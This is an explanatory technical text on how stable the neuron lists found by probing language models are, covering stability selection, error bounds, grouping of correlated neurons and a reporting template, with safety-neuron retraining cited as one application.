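All the tests so far keep the model fixed, but many published lists of neurons come from one version of a model, and readers may want to use them on another. Behrouzi and colleagues tried this with ten fine-tuned variants, which other developers had trained further for tasks such as medicine, mathematics or Korean. They took the safety neurons from each original model and retrained the neurons at the same positions in the variant. The average jailbreak success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.8%.

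The old list was clearly still useful for retraining. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights and keeps the numbering of the neurons, so the neuron at each position is a fine-tuned version of the original one. But the retraining result doesn't show whether a new probe on each variant would select the same neurons, so it isn't a stability test. The exact threshold mattered little for retraining, so a variant's own list could be quite different and work just as well.

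When a model is trained again from scratch with new random starting weights, neuron 512 in one model has no special relation to neuron 512 in the other, so neurons have to be matched by their behavior. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) did this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using GPT-2 models trained from five different random seeds. They computed the correlation between every pair of MLP neurons from different models over 100 million tokens. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs.

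This low figure measures matches between retrained models, so it doesn't imply that 95% of a neuron list would change if one resampled the probing data. A probe could select the same 20 neurons from one model in every resample, even if none of them had a counterpart in a retrained model. A neuron with a counterpart in every model could also be selected in some resamples but not others, because it has a near-copy in its own layer. The retrained models may also represent the same concept with different combinations of neurons, which a search for matching pairs would miss.

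A published list of neurons should therefore name the exact version of the model. Readers with a fine-tuned variant of that model can at least test the neurons at the same positions, while readers with a separately trained model have to run the selector again.

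## Stability selection: keeping the neurons that return in most resamples

Stability selection runs a selector on many random halves of the data and keeps only the neurons that the selector picks in most of them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced the method in *Stability Selection* (2010). It works with any selector that returns a set of neurons, and it gives an upper bound on how many neurons are kept by chance.

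### The procedure

With the activations already stored, stability selection goes as follows.

1. Choose the number *q* of neurons that each run will keep and the threshold π that a neuron's inclusion frequency must reach, for example *q* = 74 and π = 0.8. Fix both before looking at any frequencies.
2. Split the documents at random into two halves, and rescale the neurons separately in each half.
3. Run the selector on each half and keep *q* neurons. With a ranking, these are the top *q*. With an L1-penalized probe, lower the penalty until *q* neurons have non-zero weights, and drop the smallest weights if the last step overshoots.
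4. Record which neurons each half selected and the sign of each weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 50 random splits, which gives 100 lists.
6. Divide the number of lists that contain a neuron by 100. This is its inclusion frequency. The stable set contains every neuron with a frequency of at least π.
7. Check that each neuron in the stable set has the same sign in nearly all the runs that selected it.
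8. Train a fresh probe on the stable set alone, and measure its accuracy on texts that played no part in the earlier steps.

Fixing *q* also removes the need to adjust C for the smaller samples.

The sign check catches neurons whose role depends on which other neurons the run selected. Suppose neuron E has a score of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.9 with neuron F, which has a score of 0.5. In a run that selects E without F, E gets a positive weight. In an unpenalized linear fit with both, E's weight is about −0.79, because the probe uses E to subtract the part of F that is unrelated to the concept. E could therefore appear in 90% of the lists without its weight having a consistent sign. Anyone who wants to steer the model also needs the sign to decide whether to raise or lower the neuron's activation.

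A simple rule is to count only the runs in which the neuron has its more common sign. This can remove neurons from the stable set but never add any, so the error bound below still holds. *SeqMaestro* applies a related check to its final models, marking any feature whose weight has the opposite sign to the feature's own association with the label, as E's weight does when F is present.

### How many false selections to expect

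Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the expected number of false selections in the stable set is at most

q² / ((2π − 1) p)

where *p* is the number of neurons that the selector could have chosen. The proof needs two assumptions about the irrelevant neurons. They must be interchangeable, so that none of them is more likely to be selected than another, and the selector must do at least as well as random guessing. The first is implausible for activations, since an irrelevant neuron that correlates with a relevant one will enter more lists than one that doesn't. The bound also presupposes a clear division into relevant and irrelevant neurons, which may not exist.

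Shah and Samworth's version drops both assumptions by changing the definition of a false selection. A selection is now false if the neuron's true probability of being selected on a half-sample is at most *q*/*p*, the rate that random picking would give (0.8% for 74 of 9,216 neurons). The same formula holds for any selector and any number of splits, provided that the documents are independent.

The argument is short enough to follow in full for π = 0.8.

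- Let p_j be the probability that a half-sample selects neuron *j*. The two halves of a split share no documents, so both select *j* with probability p_j².
- If *j* is in at least 80 of the 100 lists, at most 20 lists lack it. These can affect at most 20 of the 50 splits, so both halves select *j* in at least 30 splits, or 60%. In general this share is 2π − 1.
- The share of splits in which both halves select *j* averages p_j². A quantity that is never negative and averages p_j² reaches 0.6 with a probability of at most p_j²/0.6.
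- For a false neuron, p_j is at most *q*/*p*, so p_j² is at most (*q*/*p*) × p_j. The p_j of all neurons add up to *q*. Adding the probabilities for all false neurons therefore gives at most *q*²/(0.6*p*).

For the 9,216 coordinates in Blicharz and Grunwald's BERT study, lists of 74 neurons and a threshold of 0.8 give a bound of 5,476/5,530, or about one false selection. Lists of 642 neurons, the average length for Cohere under the weak penalty of C = 0.05, give a bound of about 75. A weakly penalized probe can still select some of the same neurons in most resamples, but the bound no longer guarantees that few of them are false selections.

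One can also start from the number of false selections *E* that would be tolerable and solve for the length of the lists:

q = √(E (2π − 1) p)

For 9,216 neurons, rounded down, this gives:

| Tolerated false selections | π = 0.6 | π = 0.7 | π = 0.8 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 42 | 52 | 60 |
| 1 | 42 | 60 | 74 | 85 |
| 5 | 96 | 135 | 166 | 192 |

The tolerance is the expected number of false selections, not their share of the stable set. One false selection matters little in a stable set of 60 neurons but a great deal in a set of three.

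The value of *p* needs as much care as *q*. If a mean-difference filter first reduces the layer to 1,024 neurons, as in Gurnee and colleagues' protocol, the bound at *q* = 74 rises from one to about nine. But if the filter is applied separately to each half of the texts, it is part of the selector, and *p* is still the full number of neurons. Filtering once on all the labelled texts is the worst option, because both halves then depend on the same labels through the filter, so the proof no longer applies. *SeqMaestro* avoids this by removing and grouping features without using the labels.

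The bound is useless when there are few candidates. For example, selecting 10 of 12 features at a threshold of 0.8 gives a limit of 14 false selections, which is more than the number of features.

With very many candidates, the bound becomes small partly because the definition of "false" becomes so narrow. For the 348,160 MLP units of Gemma 3 4B, *q* = 22 gives a bound of 0.002, but a neuron then counts as false only if it would be selected in fewer than about 6 in 100,000 half-samples. A neuron with a 5% chance of selection doesn't count as false, though few people would want it on a list. The third step of the proof still limits the probability that any one such neuron reaches the threshold of 0.8. This probability is at most 0.4% for a neuron with a 5% chance of selection and at most 15% for one with a 30% chance.

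If the stable set uses each neuron's highest selection frequency over a grid of penalties, *q* has to be the average number of distinct neurons that a half-sample selects across the whole grid. An easy mistake is to use the number selected at a single penalty, which makes the bound too low.

### What the bound does not cover

The bound covers false selections but not the neurons that stability selection misses. Half-samples are noisier than the full dataset, so the method often misses neurons just above the cut-off. If a neuron's true score is one standard error above a fixed cut-off, a single run on the full data would select it in 84% of datasets. By the same kind of normal approximation as in earlier examples, its inclusion frequency would reach 0.8 in only 56%. Barnard makes the general point that a feature outside the stable set may still be informative, since it may duplicate a feature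 in the set or matter only in combination with others.

A probe can be accurate even if its stable set is empty. *SeqMaestro* gives a DNA example, in which models had to distinguish genome segments that regain a chemical mark quickly after the cell copies its DNA from those that regain it slowly. Models that could use only the letter at each of 200 positions reached an AUROC of about 0.81. With only ten of these features, they fell to about 0.64, and no position returned reliably in the half-samples. The information was spread over the whole segment. A concept spread over hundreds of neurons in a language model could produce the same result.

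The bound also doesn't protect against neurons that return for the wrong reason. If the machine-written texts in a dataset are longer than the human ones, a neuron that tracks length will return in every half-sample. *SeqMaestro*'s documentation states that a confound survives resampling just as a real signal does. A neuron that blends the signals of two relevant neurons, like x₃ in Zhao and Yu's simulation, also survives. Shah and Samworth's definition doesn't count either kind of neuron as a false selection, because both have a high probability of selection.

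The bound also depends on how the data is split. Blicharz and Grunwald require a neuron to be selected in at least 12 of 15 runs, which is the same 80% threshold, but their runs come from overlapping folds, so the second step of the proof doesn't hold. A dataset with shuffled labels is a useful comparison because every neuron selected from it is noise. The table gives the approximate number of the 9,216 neurons that would pass each test if a mean-difference ranking picked *q* neurons per run.

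| Neurons per run | Limit from the bound | Noise neurons in at least 80% of half-samples | Noise neurons in at least 12 of 15 overlapping folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 1 | under 0.1 | 9 |
| 642 | 75 | 6 to 7 | 160 |

The last two columns come from a normal approximation, not from a published test, and an L1-penalized probe would give different numbers. With real labels, most of the selected neurons carry a signal, so probably fewer than nine of Blicharz and Grunwald's 60 stable neurons for GPT-4 are noise. However, the bound of about one false selection does not apply to their rule.

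The comparison also shows how loose the bound is for half-samples. Shah and Samworth derive tighter bounds that allow longer lists for the same tolerance, but these require extra assumptions about the distribution of the frequencies.

Barnard's RobustModelMaker differs from the original method in two ways. It uses bootstrap samples, and it counts every feature of above-median importance as selected, so up to half of all features are selected in each run. With *q* = *p*/2 and the default threshold of 0.7, the formula gives 0.625*p*, so even with complementary halves the bound would allow more than 60% of all features to be falsely selected. Barnard prefers the simpler scheme because she finds that error control does not always carry over to nonlinear models. That seems too pessimistic about the complementary-pairs bound, which assumes nothing about the selector. The median rule is the bigger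 obstacle, and selecting a short list of fixed length in each run would remove it.

### Bias from resampling

Statisticians have good reason to distrust resampling a penalized model. Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, asked whether the bootstrap gives usable confidence intervals for the weights. Because a penalty shrinks weights on purpose, they required the intervals to contain the true weights at the stated rate only on average across all weights, not for each weight.

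The bootstrap failed even this weaker test. In a simulation with 200 observations and a squared penalty, its intervals contained the true weights less often than they should have, and the shortfall grew as the number of predictors rose from 20 to 100 to 200. Harris and Breheny attribute this to an "extra bias" that the bootstrap adds to the penalty's own bias. They find the problem worse for the lasso, possibly because so many resampled weights are exactly zero. The problem depends heavily on the strength of the penalty and occurs even with one or two predictors.

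This result is about intervals for weights, but stability selection only measures how often a neuron enters the list. With half-samples, this frequency is an unbiased estimate of the probability that the neuron is selected with half the data. The drawback is that stability selection loses borderline neurons, so the stable set is too short more often than too long.

Harris and Breheny's finding counts against a common extension of the method, which is to report each neuron's average weight across the 100 fits, with the spread over resamples as its margin of error. For a penalized probe, that margin is likely to be misleading, so the frequencies and signs are safer to publish.

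### Choosing the threshold

No theorem favors 0.8 over 0.7, so the boundary of a stable set is to some extent a convention. The bound does limit the freedom to choose. Once someone has fixed the length of the lists and the tolerated number of false selections, the threshold follows:

π = ½ (1 + q² / (E p))

If we tolerate one false selection among 9,216 neurons, lists of 52 neurons need a threshold of about 0.65, and lists of 74 need about 0.80. Meinshausen and Bühlmann also report that thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 tend to give similar results. This is true when the selection frequencies cluster near 0 and 1, and a histogram will show whether they do.

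Selection frequencies of 0.79 and 0.81 are too close to justify treating two neurons differently. With 100 half-samples from 50 splits, a frequency near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a new set of random splits of the same texts could reverse the neurons' order. Using 500 splits reduces this error to about 0.013 but doesn't reduce the variation between datasets.

*SeqMaestro* sensibly reports the size of the stable set and the value of the bound at ten thresholds from 0.55 to 1.00, along with the lowest threshold at which the bound falls below one. A paper that lists neurons could report the same values in a small table and give the frequency of every neuron in a supplementary file. Readers who prefer a stricter threshold could then apply it themselves.

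### Recent uses

*SeqMaestro* uses a procedure close to the one above, but selects properties of DNA and RNA sequences instead of neurons. It reruns the selection for each model it reports. For sparse linear models, it adjusts the penalty in each half so that about ten features remain.

It also runs two checks that would suit neuron lists. The first repeats the procedure with shuffled labels, which should give low frequencies spread over many features. The second picks five real features, generates artificial labels from them with a logistic model and checks that these five rank highest. This second check helps to interpret a result with no stable neurons for the real concept. If the procedure can recover five planted neurons with effects of a realistic size, that result is informative. If it can't, the dataset is probably too small.

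Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use resampling and signs differently in *Neural FOXP2*, which steers the model LLaMA-3 8B toward answering in Hindi or Spanish by default. They train an autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the hidden state as a combination of a few learned features, and select their "language neurons" from those features rather than from the model's own neurons.

Saha and colleagues give each feature two scores. The first measures how much more active the feature is on Hindi or Spanish sentences than on English sentences with the same meaning. The second measures whether increasing the feature makes the model more likely to begin its answer in the target language, using the median effect per unit over three sizes of increase. They set negative scores to zero and multiply the two, so a feature qualifies only if both are positive. This sign requirement is stronger than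 agreement between probe weights because it concerns the effect on the model's output. But the method compares sizes of intervention, not resamples, so it doesn't show whether the sign would hold on new sentences.

Their bootstrap instead starts after the language neurons have been chosen. They resample the sentences, recompute the main directions of change from English to the target language within the chosen set, and measure how well the directions from different resamples align, on a scale from 0 to 1. The main results table reports bootstrap stability as 0.91 for the full method, 0.63 for a version without the steering directions and 0.22 for the same number of random features. It is unclear how these values relate to the alignment measure, because the table also gives 0.18 for simply asking the model to answer in Hindi or Spanish, and a prompt has no steering directions.

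Either way, 0.91 is not an overlap between lists of language neurons. Testing the list would mean repeating the feature ranking in each half-sample and reporting how often each feature makes the list. The autoencoder should stay fixed at first, because retraining it can produce different features in a different order, and comparing the lists would then require matching features by their behavior.

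### What it costs

Stability selection replaces one fit with a hundred, but Blicharz and Grunwald's hour-long sweep on a laptop averaged about 1.1 seconds per fit. At that rate, fitting 100 half-samples takes about two minutes. If each half-sample needs ten fits to find the penalty that keeps *q* neurons, the total is under 20 minutes per concept. These estimates are rough because many fits in the sweep used small samples or strong penalties and probably ran faster than average.

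Computing time rises with the number of neurons. Gemma 3 4B has about 38 times as many MLP units as BERT has hidden-state coordinates. If the time per fit grows in proportion, 100 fits take a little over an hour, and searching for the penalty could extend this to most of a day. Memory may be a tighter limit than time, because the activations for 7,500 texts take up about 10 gigabytes at 32 bits per value.

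Anyone who also wants a cross-validated accuracy has to repeat stability selection inside each training fold. Barnard insists on this, because selecting neurons on all the texts and then testing on some of them inflates the accuracy. With five folds, this takes 500 half-sample fits, or about ten minutes for the BERT coordinates at a fixed penalty. A single held-out set takes less compute and works just as well if it contains enough texts.

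### When near-copies divide the selections

Correlated neurons are a more serious problem for stability selection than any of the above. If every run selects one of two near-identical neurons, but not always the same one, both may fall short of the threshold. *SeqMaestro*'s documentation describes this as near-duplicates splitting the vote, and warns that a feature can appear in the final model and still look unstable.

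Suppose the list has one place left for the two neurons from the earlier example, which have a correlation of 0.95, and the one with the higher score gets it. The table gives the share of datasets in which each outcome would occur with a threshold of 0.8, using the same approximation as before.

| True scores and number of texts | Only neuron 1 is stable | Only neuron 2 is stable | Neither is stable |
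|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50, any number | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.50 and 0.49, 500 texts | 45% | 6% | 49% |
| 0.50 and 0.49, 5,000 texts | 92% | 0.1% | 8% |

When two neurons have equal scores, stability selection discards both in 60% of datasets. In the other 40%, it keeps one as stable, although the two are equally good. All the half-samples come from the same dataset, so a neuron that is slightly ahead in that dataset by chance will also be ahead in most of the halves. Taking more half-samples does not help, and when the scores are equal, neither does adding more texts.

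Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed the randomized lasso to deal with correlated predictors. It gives every neuron its own randomly chosen penalty and redraws these penalties in each run:

(1/2n) Σ_i (y_i − w·x_i)² + λ Σ_j |w_j| / W_j

Each W_j is a random number between a chosen minimum α and 1, and a smaller W_j means a heavier penalty. Multiplying each rescaled neuron by its W_j and running the ordinary lasso selects the same neurons as applying these penalties directly, so the method needs no special software.

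Random penalties help with a neuron that wins by blending other neurons' signals. In Zhao and Yu's failing case, the ordinary lasso always includes the irrelevant blend x₃ when it has enough data. Now let each W_j be 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. With unlimited data and a small λ, the lasso leaves x₃ out whenever

⅔ (1/W₁ + 1/W₂) < 1/W₃

The lasso leaves x₃ out when x₃ has the heavy penalty and at least one of the relevant predictors does not, which happens in 3 of 8 runs. So x₃ has an inclusion frequency of 0.625, while x₁ and x₂ are selected in every run. A threshold of 0.8 keeps exactly the relevant predictors, x₁ and x₂. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove more generally that the randomized lasso can find the relevant predictors in some cases where the irrepresentable condition fails.

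Random penalties can split selections between near-copies and leave both out of the stable set. With unlimited texts and λ = 0.35, the ordinary lasso always selects neuron 1 (true score 0.50) and never neuron 2 (0.49). If each W_j is 0.8 or 1 with equal probability, neuron 2 is selected instead whenever neuron 1 alone has the heavier penalty, so the selection frequencies become 75% and 25%. These frequencies better reflect that neuron 2 can replace neuron 1, but both fall below a threshold of 0.8, so the stable set contains neither.

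An elastic net with a strong enough squared penalty avoids this by selecting both neurons together, so both can reach the threshold. They then take up two of the *q* places, and a group of ten near-copies would take up ten. Lowering the threshold is a poor alternative because five interchangeable neurons sharing one place would have an average frequency of only 20%, and the bound applies only to thresholds above 0.5. If the selector is meant to keep only one neuron from each group, it is better to report how often it selects any member of the group.

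## Reporting groups of correlated neurons

Stability selection can discard two near-copies because each takes selections away from the other. Counting selections by group avoids this. The procedure is:

1. Compute the absolute correlation |ρ| between every pair of neurons from the stored activations, without using the labels.
2. Cluster the neurons, using 1 − |ρ| as the distance between two of them. Every neuron goes into exactly one group, and many groups will have a single member.
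3. Run the selector on the half-samples as before, still on individual neurons.
4. Count a group as selected in a run if the run selects at least one of its members. The share of such runs is the group's inclusion frequency.

In the two-neuron example with 500 texts per run, the inclusion frequency is 89% for neuron 1 and 43% for neuron 2. Every run selects at least one of them, so the group's inclusion frequency is 100%. A threshold of 90% drops both neurons but keeps the group. Of the two neurons, a threshold of 80% would keep only neuron 1, and readers would not learn that neuron 2 is almost as good.

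Readers can't work out a group's frequency from those of its members. If two neurons are selected in 89% and 43% of runs, their group's frequency could be anywhere from 89% to 100%, so readers need the full table of runs to calculate it.

### Forming the groups

Leaving out the labels prevents the grouping from favoring neurons that happen to fit the concept in one sample, but the groups can still depend on the concept. If half the texts have the concept, two neurons that are otherwise unrelated have a correlation equal to the product of their scores. This is 0.25 for two scores of 0.5, but 0.81 for two scores of 0.9. Most cut-offs would put the second pair in one group, although their errors are unrelated and a probe does better with both neurons than with either alone. When scores are this high, the correlation is worth checking separately among texts with the concept and texts without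 it.

The groups also depend on the clustering method. Single linkage joins two groups if any neuron in one is close enough to any neuron in the other, so it can build long chains. Suppose neuron B has a correlation of 0.6 with both A and C, but A and C are uncorrelated. With a cut-off at a correlation of 0.5, single linkage puts all three in one group. Complete linkage requires every pair in a group to pass the cut-off, which suits a claim that the members can replace one another.

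No theorem gives the right cut-off, but it can be chosen by considering how well one neuron substitutes for another. If neuron 2 predicts the concept only through its correlation ρ with neuron 1, its score is ρ times neuron 1's score. If neuron 1 scores 0.50, neuron 2 would score 0.475 at a correlation of 0.95, but only 0.25 at a correlation of 0.5. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore produces groups of related neurons, many of them poor substitutes. Complete linkage at 0.7 is a reasonable start, with 0.8 and 0.9 as checks. Cut-offs below 0.3 are risky in small datasets because unrelated neurons can correlate by chance. With 500 independent texts, the largest of the 42 million correlations among BERT's 9,216 neurons would be about 0.25 even if all the neurons were unrelated.

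The full correlation matrix for these coordinates takes about 340 megabytes. For the 348,160 MLP units of Gemma 3 4B, it would take about 485 gigabytes, so one would have to cluster within each layer.

### Cluster stability selection

Earlier researchers counted selections by group. In *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022), Faletto and Bien added a way to combine a group's members and proved that the usual error bound still holds.

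They also proved that ordinary stability selection can rank the weakest of three predictors first. Suppose that two features are equally good, nearly noise-free copies of a hidden signal that best predicts the outcome, and that a third, independent feature predicts the outcome slightly less well than either copy. With enough data, the first two features that the lasso selects are almost always one of the copies and the third feature. The third feature's inclusion frequency therefore approaches 100%, while each copy's approaches 50%.

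Faletto and Bien then simulated 200 observations of 100 features: ten copies of a strong hidden signal, ten weaker predictors and 80 irrelevant ones. Over 1,000 repetitions, stability selection tended to select none of the ten copies. For most list lengths, it was still the most stable method because it kept selecting the same weaker predictors, but it predicted less accurately than the grouped version. A selector can therefore be highly stable while leaving out the best predictors.

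The grouped version had an advantage in this simulation because it was given the correct groups. In a test on real data, the groups had to be estimated, using single-linkage clustering with a cut-off of 0.5. The task was to predict the flowering time of 1,058 plants from 1,000 genetic variants. Over 100 random splits of the data, a grouped version again predicted best, and the versions that average a group's members were the most stable at the list lengths that gave the best predictions.

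To use a group in a probe, the method replaces the group's neurons with a weighted average of their activations. The three choices of weights are shown here for the two-neuron example, with the score each average would have.

| Weights | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to inclusion frequency | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.502 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.501 |
| Most frequently selected member only | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

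The choice hardly matters here because the two neurons share almost all their noise. It matters more when each member has its own noise, which averaging reduces. The best weights are then inversely proportional to each member's noise variance. Frequency weights can approximate these because the lasso tends to pick cleaner copies more often. In a simulation with five good and ten poor copies, frequency weights gave the best predictions. The last option has the advantage of naming a single neuron, but it was less accurate and less stable in these tests.

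Because the distance uses absolute correlations, a group can contain neurons whose activations move in opposite directions. Their signs have to be aligned before averaging, or the activations will cancel out.

In the error bound, *q* and *p* are now numbers of groups instead of neurons. The bound holds for any grouping fixed in advance, even a poor one, but merging neurons weakens it. If a half-sample selects 60 of 2,000 groups on average, the bound at a threshold of 0.8 is three false groups. The safest way to fix the groups in advance is to compute them on separate, unlabelled texts of the same kind.

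### Scores that give credit for substitutes

Sechidis and colleagues replace the number of shared neurons with an effective overlap, so that selecting a near-copy of a neuron still counts toward agreement between two lists. They add up the absolute correlations over every pair made of one neuron from each list, counting 1 when both are the same neuron.

In an example with six neurons, neurons 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.95, as do neurons 3 and 4, and all other pairs are uncorrelated. One run selects {1, 3} and another selects {2, 4}. The Jaccard similarity is 0, and the score of Nogueira and colleagues is −0.5, below the 0 expected by chance. However, the effective overlap is 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.9, out of a possible 2.

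The corrected score compares this shortfall with the shortfall for random lists:

Φ_C = 1 − (shortfall between runs) / (shortfall between random lists)

The shortfall is the average effective overlap of a list with itself minus its average effective overlap with another list. Between the two runs, it is 2 − 1.9 = 0.1. For random pairs of neurons, it is 2.25 − 1.09 = 1.16, where 2.25 is above 2 because a random list sometimes contains two near-copies. The score is 1 − 0.1/1.16 = 0.91. If no neurons are correlated, the formula reduces to the score of Nogueira and colleagues.

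Sechidis and colleagues conclude that scores that ignore correlation systematically underestimate stability. This holds for the overlap, which correcting for correlation can only increase, but not always for the final score. If the runs had selected {1, 2} and {5, 6}, the correction would lower the score from −0.5 to about −1.5, because the second run would have replaced a whole group with unrelated neurons.

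Raw correlations inflate the overlap between long lists. With 500 texts, two unrelated neurons have an average absolute correlation of about 0.036 by chance. Two lists of 74 neurons form 5,476 pairs, so chance correlations add about 195 to an overlap that should be at most 74. Comparison with random lists removes this excess on average, but it is simpler to count a pair as 1 if its correlation is above a cut-off and 0 if it is below. Sechidis and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 in their experiments on ten public datasets.

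With a simple correlation cut-off, one neuron can still be counted as a match twice if it is correlated with two neurons on the other list that are unrelated to each other. Counting a pair as 1 only if both neurons belong to the same group from the clustering step prevents this. The shortfall is then 0 only if both lists contain the same number of neurons from every group.

The correction can change which selector looks more stable. In data from a lung cancer trial with 1,217 patients, Sechidis and colleagues compared two methods for selecting biomarkers, each run 50 times with 5% of the patients left out. The first method had the higher ordinary score, but the second had the higher corrected score because many of the changes in its selections were swaps between measurements of the same receptor, of liver function or of blood cells.

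Several other scores give credit for similar features. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared seven of them on four real datasets and found that those corrected for chance gave almost identical results, while the one uncorrected score differed most. Correcting for chance therefore seems to matter more than exactly how a score credits substitutes. *Robust Selection Stability Estimation in Correlated Spaces* also accounts for how much correlated variables jointly contribute to the predictions.

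### Grouping neurons after selection

NeST, Behrouzi and colleagues' method for retraining safety neurons, also groups neurons, but only after selecting them. A selected neuron's activation profile lists its highest activation on each probing prompt. Within each layer, NeST clusters these profiles with k-means, which groups them so that each is as close as possible to its cluster's average.

They choose the number of clusters using the silhouette score. For each neuron, let *a* be its average distance to the other neurons in its cluster and *b* its average distance to the neurons in the nearest other cluster. The score is the average of (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*) over all neurons, and it approaches 1 when clusters are compact and far apart. If no split scores above a set threshold, all the selected neurons in that part of the layer form one cluster.

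Retraining then applies the same change to the incoming weights of every neuron in a cluster. The table compares this approach with two alternatives, with results averaged over ten chat models.

| Neurons that share an update | Jailbreak success rate | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All selected neurons in a layer | 1.5% | 0.3 million |
| Neurons in the same cluster | 1.1% | 0.4 million |
| None | 0.3% | 5.3 million |

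Separate updates worked better in seven of the ten models but needed about 13 times as many parameters. Clustering beat a single update per layer in only six. Behrouzi and colleagues did not compare their clusters with random ones of the same number and size, so the benefit could come from having more parameters to train and not from grouping similar neurons. They do have separate evidence that the clusters are meaningful. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, training pushed neurons' weights in more similar directions within clusters than between them.

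These clusters work for sharing updates but would not fix an unstable neuron list. They contain only neurons the probe selected, so they miss any near-copy it left out. K-means also groups profiles by distance rather than correlation. The profiles (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) have a correlation of 1 but are 17.3 apart, while (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have a correlation of −1 and are only 2.8 apart. Rescaling each profile to mean 0 and variance 1, and aligning the signs, would make grouping by distance more like grouping by correlation.

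### From groups to subspaces

Clustering by pairwise correlation misses redundancy that involves several neurons at once. In the French example, any cut-off above about 0.33 leaves each of the four neurons in its own group, even though {A, B} can replace {C, D}. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) criticises cluster stability selection for depending heavily on the chosen groups, and argues for continuous measures of similarity between subspaces. A subspace contains every weighted sum of a set of directions. For example, the weighted sums of two non-parallel directions form a plane.

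Evidence from sparse autoencoders, the kind of network that Saha and colleagues used to find language neurons, suggests that subspaces can reproduce when individual units do not. Each feature a sparse autoencoder learns is a direction in activation space. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the hidden state at layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. A feature counted as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

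On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The researchers called a feature stable if it reappeared at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappeared at most 5% of the time. More training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but that share leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

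The unstable features were spread less evenly over the space than the stable ones. Their effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of directions fills, was 59% to 65% of the maximum, compared with 80% to 81% for stable features. The main directions of one autoencoder's unstable features also accounted for a second autoencoder's unstable features nearly as well as the second autoencoder's own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that autoencoders trained with different seeds often learn different axes within the same region.

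Using artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, they showed that this mechanism can produce instability. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and autoencoders recovered them almost perfectly with every seed. The other 20 lay in one plane and reappeared only about 25% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that this does not show that the mechanism explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

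The unstable features are also "lower-rank" only in a relative sense, since they still fill between 450 and 500 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's hidden state. A random subspace of 460 dimensions would capture on average 60% of a direction's squared length, so some agreement between seeds is guaranteed. The close match between each autoencoder's own main directions and those from other seeds is better evidence than the overlap alone.

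These numbers don't apply to neuron lists. An autoencoder learns its directions from scratch, so they can rotate from seed to seed, while a probe can only select from the model's fixed neurons. Unstable features also mattered little to GPT-2's predictions. Removing them did less damage than removing stable ones, even with four times as many removed to allow for their lower activity. But an unstable neuron may be a near-copy of a very important one.

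Two runs can still be compared by applying their probes to the same held-out texts and correlating the weighted sums. In the two-neuron example, the sums from a probe that uses only neuron 1 and a probe that uses only neuron 2 have a correlation of 0.95. For {A, B} and {C, D}, the sums are identical. Any two accurate probes will agree to some extent because both track the label, so the correlation should be computed separately for texts with the concept and texts without it.

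### Where groups mislead

Large groups are more likely to be selected by chance. The table shows how often a run that picks 74 of 9,216 neurons at random would pick at least one neuron from a group.

| Neurons in the group | Runs that select the group by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 50 | 33% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 200 | 80% |

A group of 200 neurons can therefore reach a threshold of 0.8 without any relation to the concept. The error bound doesn't cover this case, because it doesn't count a group with such a high chance of selection as false. Even when the relation is real, reporting that some of 200 neurons predict French is of little use. A stricter cut-off may split the group into smaller ones that still recur.

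The groups also vary between samples. The standard error of a correlation is about (1 − ρ²)/√n, or 0.03 for a correlation of 0.7 and 250 texts. Two neurons with a true correlation of 0.72 would therefore fall below a cut-off of 0.7 in about a quarter of such samples. Counting selections with separate groups for each half-sample would make it hard to match groups across half-samples. It is easier to count selections with one fixed grouping, then repeat only the clustering in each half-sample and report how often each pair of group members stays together. The selection frequencies also need recalculating at the other cut-offs, which takes no new fits because the table of runs stays the same.

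Neurons that are highly correlated on one dataset may respond differently to other kinds of text, and adding more texts from the same source won't reveal this. Suppose one on-off neuron responds to French and another to any Romance language. Their correlation is 1 on a dataset of French and German texts, but it falls to 0.5 when Spanish is added so that each language supplies a third of the texts. Anyone who relied on the first dataset and used the second neuron to detect French would get false alarms on Spanish. Before calling neurons interchangeable, one should measure their correlation on a broader set of texts.

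Anyone who wants to switch off a group still has to specify which neurons to change. This choice matters because members with similar activations can have different outgoing weights, and so different effects on the model. Switching off one member may also do nothing, as with the neurons for "an", so a useful test changes the representative alone, then the other members, then all of them.

### A reporting template

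A paper should first state the selector, the number of neurons it could choose from, the texts used for the correlations, the clustering method, the cut-off and the number of groups. It should then give an entry for each stable group like the one below, which uses the two-neuron example and assumes that each run selects about 74 of 9,216 neurons.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Members | Neurons 1 and 2 |
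| Group inclusion frequency | 100% |
| Frequency expected from random picking | 1.6% |
| Member inclusion frequencies | 89% and 43% |
| Signs of the weights | Both positive |
| Lowest correlation within the group | 0.95 |
| Half-samples in which the members stay together | 100% |
| Representative | Neuron 1, the more frequently selected |
| Score of the representative and best substitute | 0.50 and 0.49 |

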